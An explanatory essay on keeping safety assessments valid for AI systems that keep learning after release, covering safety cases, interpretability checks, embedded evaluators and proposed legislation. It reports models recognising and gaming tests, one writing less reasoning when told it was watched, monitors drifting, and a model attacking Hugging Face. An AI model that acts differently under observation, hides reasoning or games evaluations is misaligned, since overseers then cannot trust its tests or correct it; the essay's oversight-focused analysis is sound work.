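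0.1 / (1 − 0.98) = 5 points.

The price is that each copy also gradually loses some of what it learned for its own customer.

They also suggest being careful with any built-in objective that makes a system explore. A system that seeks novelty will visit more of its possible end states, so evaluators are more likely to see them, but small differences will affect it more. A system that tries to avoid surprises is steadier but may settle into a state that is hard to escape.

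Gated adaptation limits how much experience a system can accumulate before its learning has to stop. With the 23-night forecast above, the company would pause the learning by night 23 and test the assistant again. Circuit breakers pause or undo the learning when the monitor can no longer predict how the system will change. The coding assistant's change plan stops the learning after failed tests, while a circuit breaker could stop it before any test had failed.

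All of this is voluntary. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect market and reputational pressure to persuade some developers but not others, and they leave regulation to future work.

Other research on the safety of continual learning has similar aims. Barez suggests separating the "stable" parts of a model, which would hold its safety behaviour, from "plastic" parts that learn. He also wants evaluators to state how long their results will remain valid. Storing memory as readable text would also help. Another idea is to keep the tested release model running and hand a conversation back to it if the replies of the version that has continued learning differ too much from what the release model would have written.

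Some of this research could also speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. For example, a realistic sandbox for six months of office work would be as useful for training an agent as for testing one.

### Safety cases that stay open

A company also has to decide how a bad result or forecast affects its overall judgement that a product is safe. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for this purpose. The developer links each claim in its safety argument to live indicators and reopens the claim if an indicator fails. The researchers adapted the method from self-driving cars and demonstrated it on a template for the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

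For the coding assistant, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Live indicator | The company reopens the claim if |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives attackers little real help | Nightly score on exploit problems | It solves more than 20% |
| It refuses most malware requests | Nightly refusal test | It fulfils more than 8% |
| Filters catch most of the exploit code it writes | Known exploit code that staff send through the filters | The filters catch less than 90% |
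| Few of its users want to attack anyone | Share of requests that ask for exploits | The share doubles |

The limits in the first two rows are the same as in the change plan. The safety case also records which claims depend on one another, which a list of separate limits wouldn't show. While the assistant is bad at writing exploits, the company can argue that an occasional failure to refuse does little harm. Once the assistant's exploit score passes 20%, that argument no longer works, and the company has to reassess refusals and filters even if their own indicators haven't moved.

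A dynamic safety case can only monitor claims that somebody thought to include. An indicator may also stop measuring what it is supposed to. If the assistant learns to recognise the nightly refusal test, it will keep passing even after the claim becomes false. The company therefore needs people to check from time to time whether each indicator still supports its claim, which is hard to automate.

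### Looking for the mechanism behind a refusal

The methods so far all rely on how the assistant behaves. Barez proposes also using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to check that the parts of the network that produce refusals are still intact.

In outline, researchers would record the network's internal activity while it responds to harmful and harmless requests, and look for patterns, called features, that appear when it refuses. To check whether a feature contributes to refusals, they would suppress it and see whether the refusals stopped. After each update, they would rerun the same requests and compare the feature's strength with its strength on day 0.

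Barez sees three advantages in checking a model's internal mechanisms over testing its behaviour. If researchers had found the 50 features that implement refusal, they could check those instead of trying a vast number of prompts. The checks might require little enough computation to run on every update. They could also give an earlier warning, because a mechanism might weaken considerably before the model started failing tests.

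He calls this a research gap and offers no experiments. Existing methods generally map a model at one moment, and researchers would need what he calls "differential interpretability" to tell whether a feature had survived a million updates. A weak signal might mean that the refusal mechanism had faded, or that the model now refused in another way. A strong signal could also be misleading, because the assistant might still have a working mechanism for refusing malware requests but no longer recognise some of them as malware.

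Anthropic did something related with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it tracked the model's awareness of tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the company found that internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. When researchers suppressed these representations, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

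This shows that a developer can follow some features through the training of a frontier model and test whether they affect behaviour. It doesn't show that refusal features are equally easy to follow, or that anyone can repeat this work with few resources after every update. Anthropic also studied training before release, when it controlled the data.

If a company used such a check to reject every update that weakened the 50 features, it might select updates that kept those features strong while the model's behaviour changed in some other way. The check is more trustworthy if the company uses it only to decide when to investigate.

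### Would continuous assessment work in practice?

Barez raises the objection that a model under constant evaluation could learn to pass the evaluations instead of learning to be safe. If developers switch off learning during tests and leave test conversations out of the training data, the model cannot learn directly from the tests.

Even if no test conversation enters the training data, the tests can still influence which model users get, because the company uses them to choose which updates to keep. If it prepares several updates each night and keeps any that passes, a bad one can get through by chance, just as it can when the company retries after a failed test. The company can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and reserving some tests for the full assessment.

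Models can also become better at recognising tests without continual learning, as Sonnet 4.5 did. Somewhat reassuringly, Transformer reports that the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models when Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested, so only part of its improvement came from recognising the tests. But Anthropic could measure this only by intervening inside the model, which few outside testers can do.

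Monitoring can also change behaviour. Rodriguez says in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that GPT-6 Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. A company that monitors an assistant's written reasoning would have to watch for a drop in how much the assistant writes.

Monitors that a company calibrates on the release version can also become outdated. If the company retrains a monitor as the assistant changes, the two may drift together without anyone noticing. To check for this, the company could keep a set of harmful answers labelled by human experts and add new ones from the current version every month. If the monitor caught 95% of the old examples but 70% of the new ones, the company would know that the monitor was out of date. Pacchiardi and colleagues think ordinary output filters will remain useful for things that learning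 doesn't affect, such as toxic language, though these filters may detect a new kind of harm too late or not at all.

Private copies make everything more expensive. If 2,000 customers each have their own assistant, a nightly check of every copy costs 2,000 times as much as a check of one. Forecasting might reduce this. Suppose that a forecast costs a hundredth as much as a nightly check. The company could run forecasts for all 2,000 copies and then test only the 100 with the worst results, for a total cost of

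2,000 × 0.01 + 100 = 120 checks,

or 6% of the full amount. The saving is worthless if the monitor ranks the copies badly, so the company should also test some at random.

Privacy is a harder problem. A predictive monitor needs access to the system's state, which may include a customer's private code and, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note, facts such as an API key or a billing record. The company could run its checks on the customer's own computers and collect only the scores, but then it could learn that a copy had become dangerous without seeing the conversations that explained why. This is less of a problem for a shared model, since the company already collects the data it trains on, but outside evaluators may not be allowed to see that data.

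### Who would do the checking?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the evaluators would examine training processes as well as finished models, and check whether a company followed the practices it claimed to follow. Anthropic committed to this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

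Evaluators who stay inside a company are much better placed to follow a changing system than testers who get a near-final checkpoint for three days. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, whereas bank examiners work for the state.

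Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish.

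OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. One of them, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and said that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table also draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

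| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls, over four months | Only agreed models, periods and questions; OpenAI selects the staff it can talk to |
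| METR, at OpenAI | Dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, and whether OpenAI's systems can detect it | The scope of the second part was still under discussion in November |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks from early December | No publication of results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

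Goodfire's work is the closest of these to Barez's proposal, because the company specialises in interpretability and will observe training runs as they happen. Apollo Research can look at intermediate versions of models and at training data. Both should learn more about how a model changes than they could by testing the finished model.

Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good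 Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the arrangement doesn't meet the September commitment.

Some of the terms are better than these criticisms suggest. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least judge how much the limits affected the results. It will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing and facilities costs.

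Outside assessors may also struggle to keep up. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by an organisation that is suing OpenAI, points out that the researchers had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. They were investigating only one incident. A team following a product that changed every night would face new material every day and would probably depend on AI agents even more.

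For the coding assistant, the most important limit is Anthropic's exclusion of customer data. Evaluators can learn a great deal about a frozen model without reading what customers type, but a model that learns from its customers every night is trained on those conversations. An evaluator who couldn't see them could tell that the assistant had started refusing less often, but would have trouble finding out why. Barez argues that auditors of a learning system need continuing access to its training data, updates and current weights. Summaries without personal details might be a workable compromise, but someone independent would have to check how the company produced them.

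### Amodei's legislative principles

The evaluators are there by agreement with the companies, which could end or narrow their access. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed making such access a legal requirement, as one of five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises the details:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it.
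- A government body, or a third party it authorises, would test and audit models. Authorities could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
- Authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of ability without meeting matching safety and security standards.

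The first principle would make assessment happen earlier, which might have helped with the model that attacked Hugging Face before being released. But starting to train a model, starting to use it and releasing it are single events, and the coding assistant would have passed all three by day 0. The powers to stop training suit a learning product better, because an authority could use them on night 120 as easily as on day 0. The authority would still need current evidence about the assistant, which the embedded evaluators could supply if they had access to the right data.

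In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports audited risk assessments but doubts that a law could easily stop an unwilling company from gaming them. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote a framework to comply with California's law that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. His concern applies more strongly to continuous assessment, where a company can choose the indicators, the limits and the simulated users as well as write the report.

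Anthropic is trying out its own, shorter waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model in research meant to make the next generation more capable, so that people have time to study it first. The rule is simple to apply when training ends on a known date. The coding assistant's training has no single end date, so the 14 days would either never begin or start again every night.
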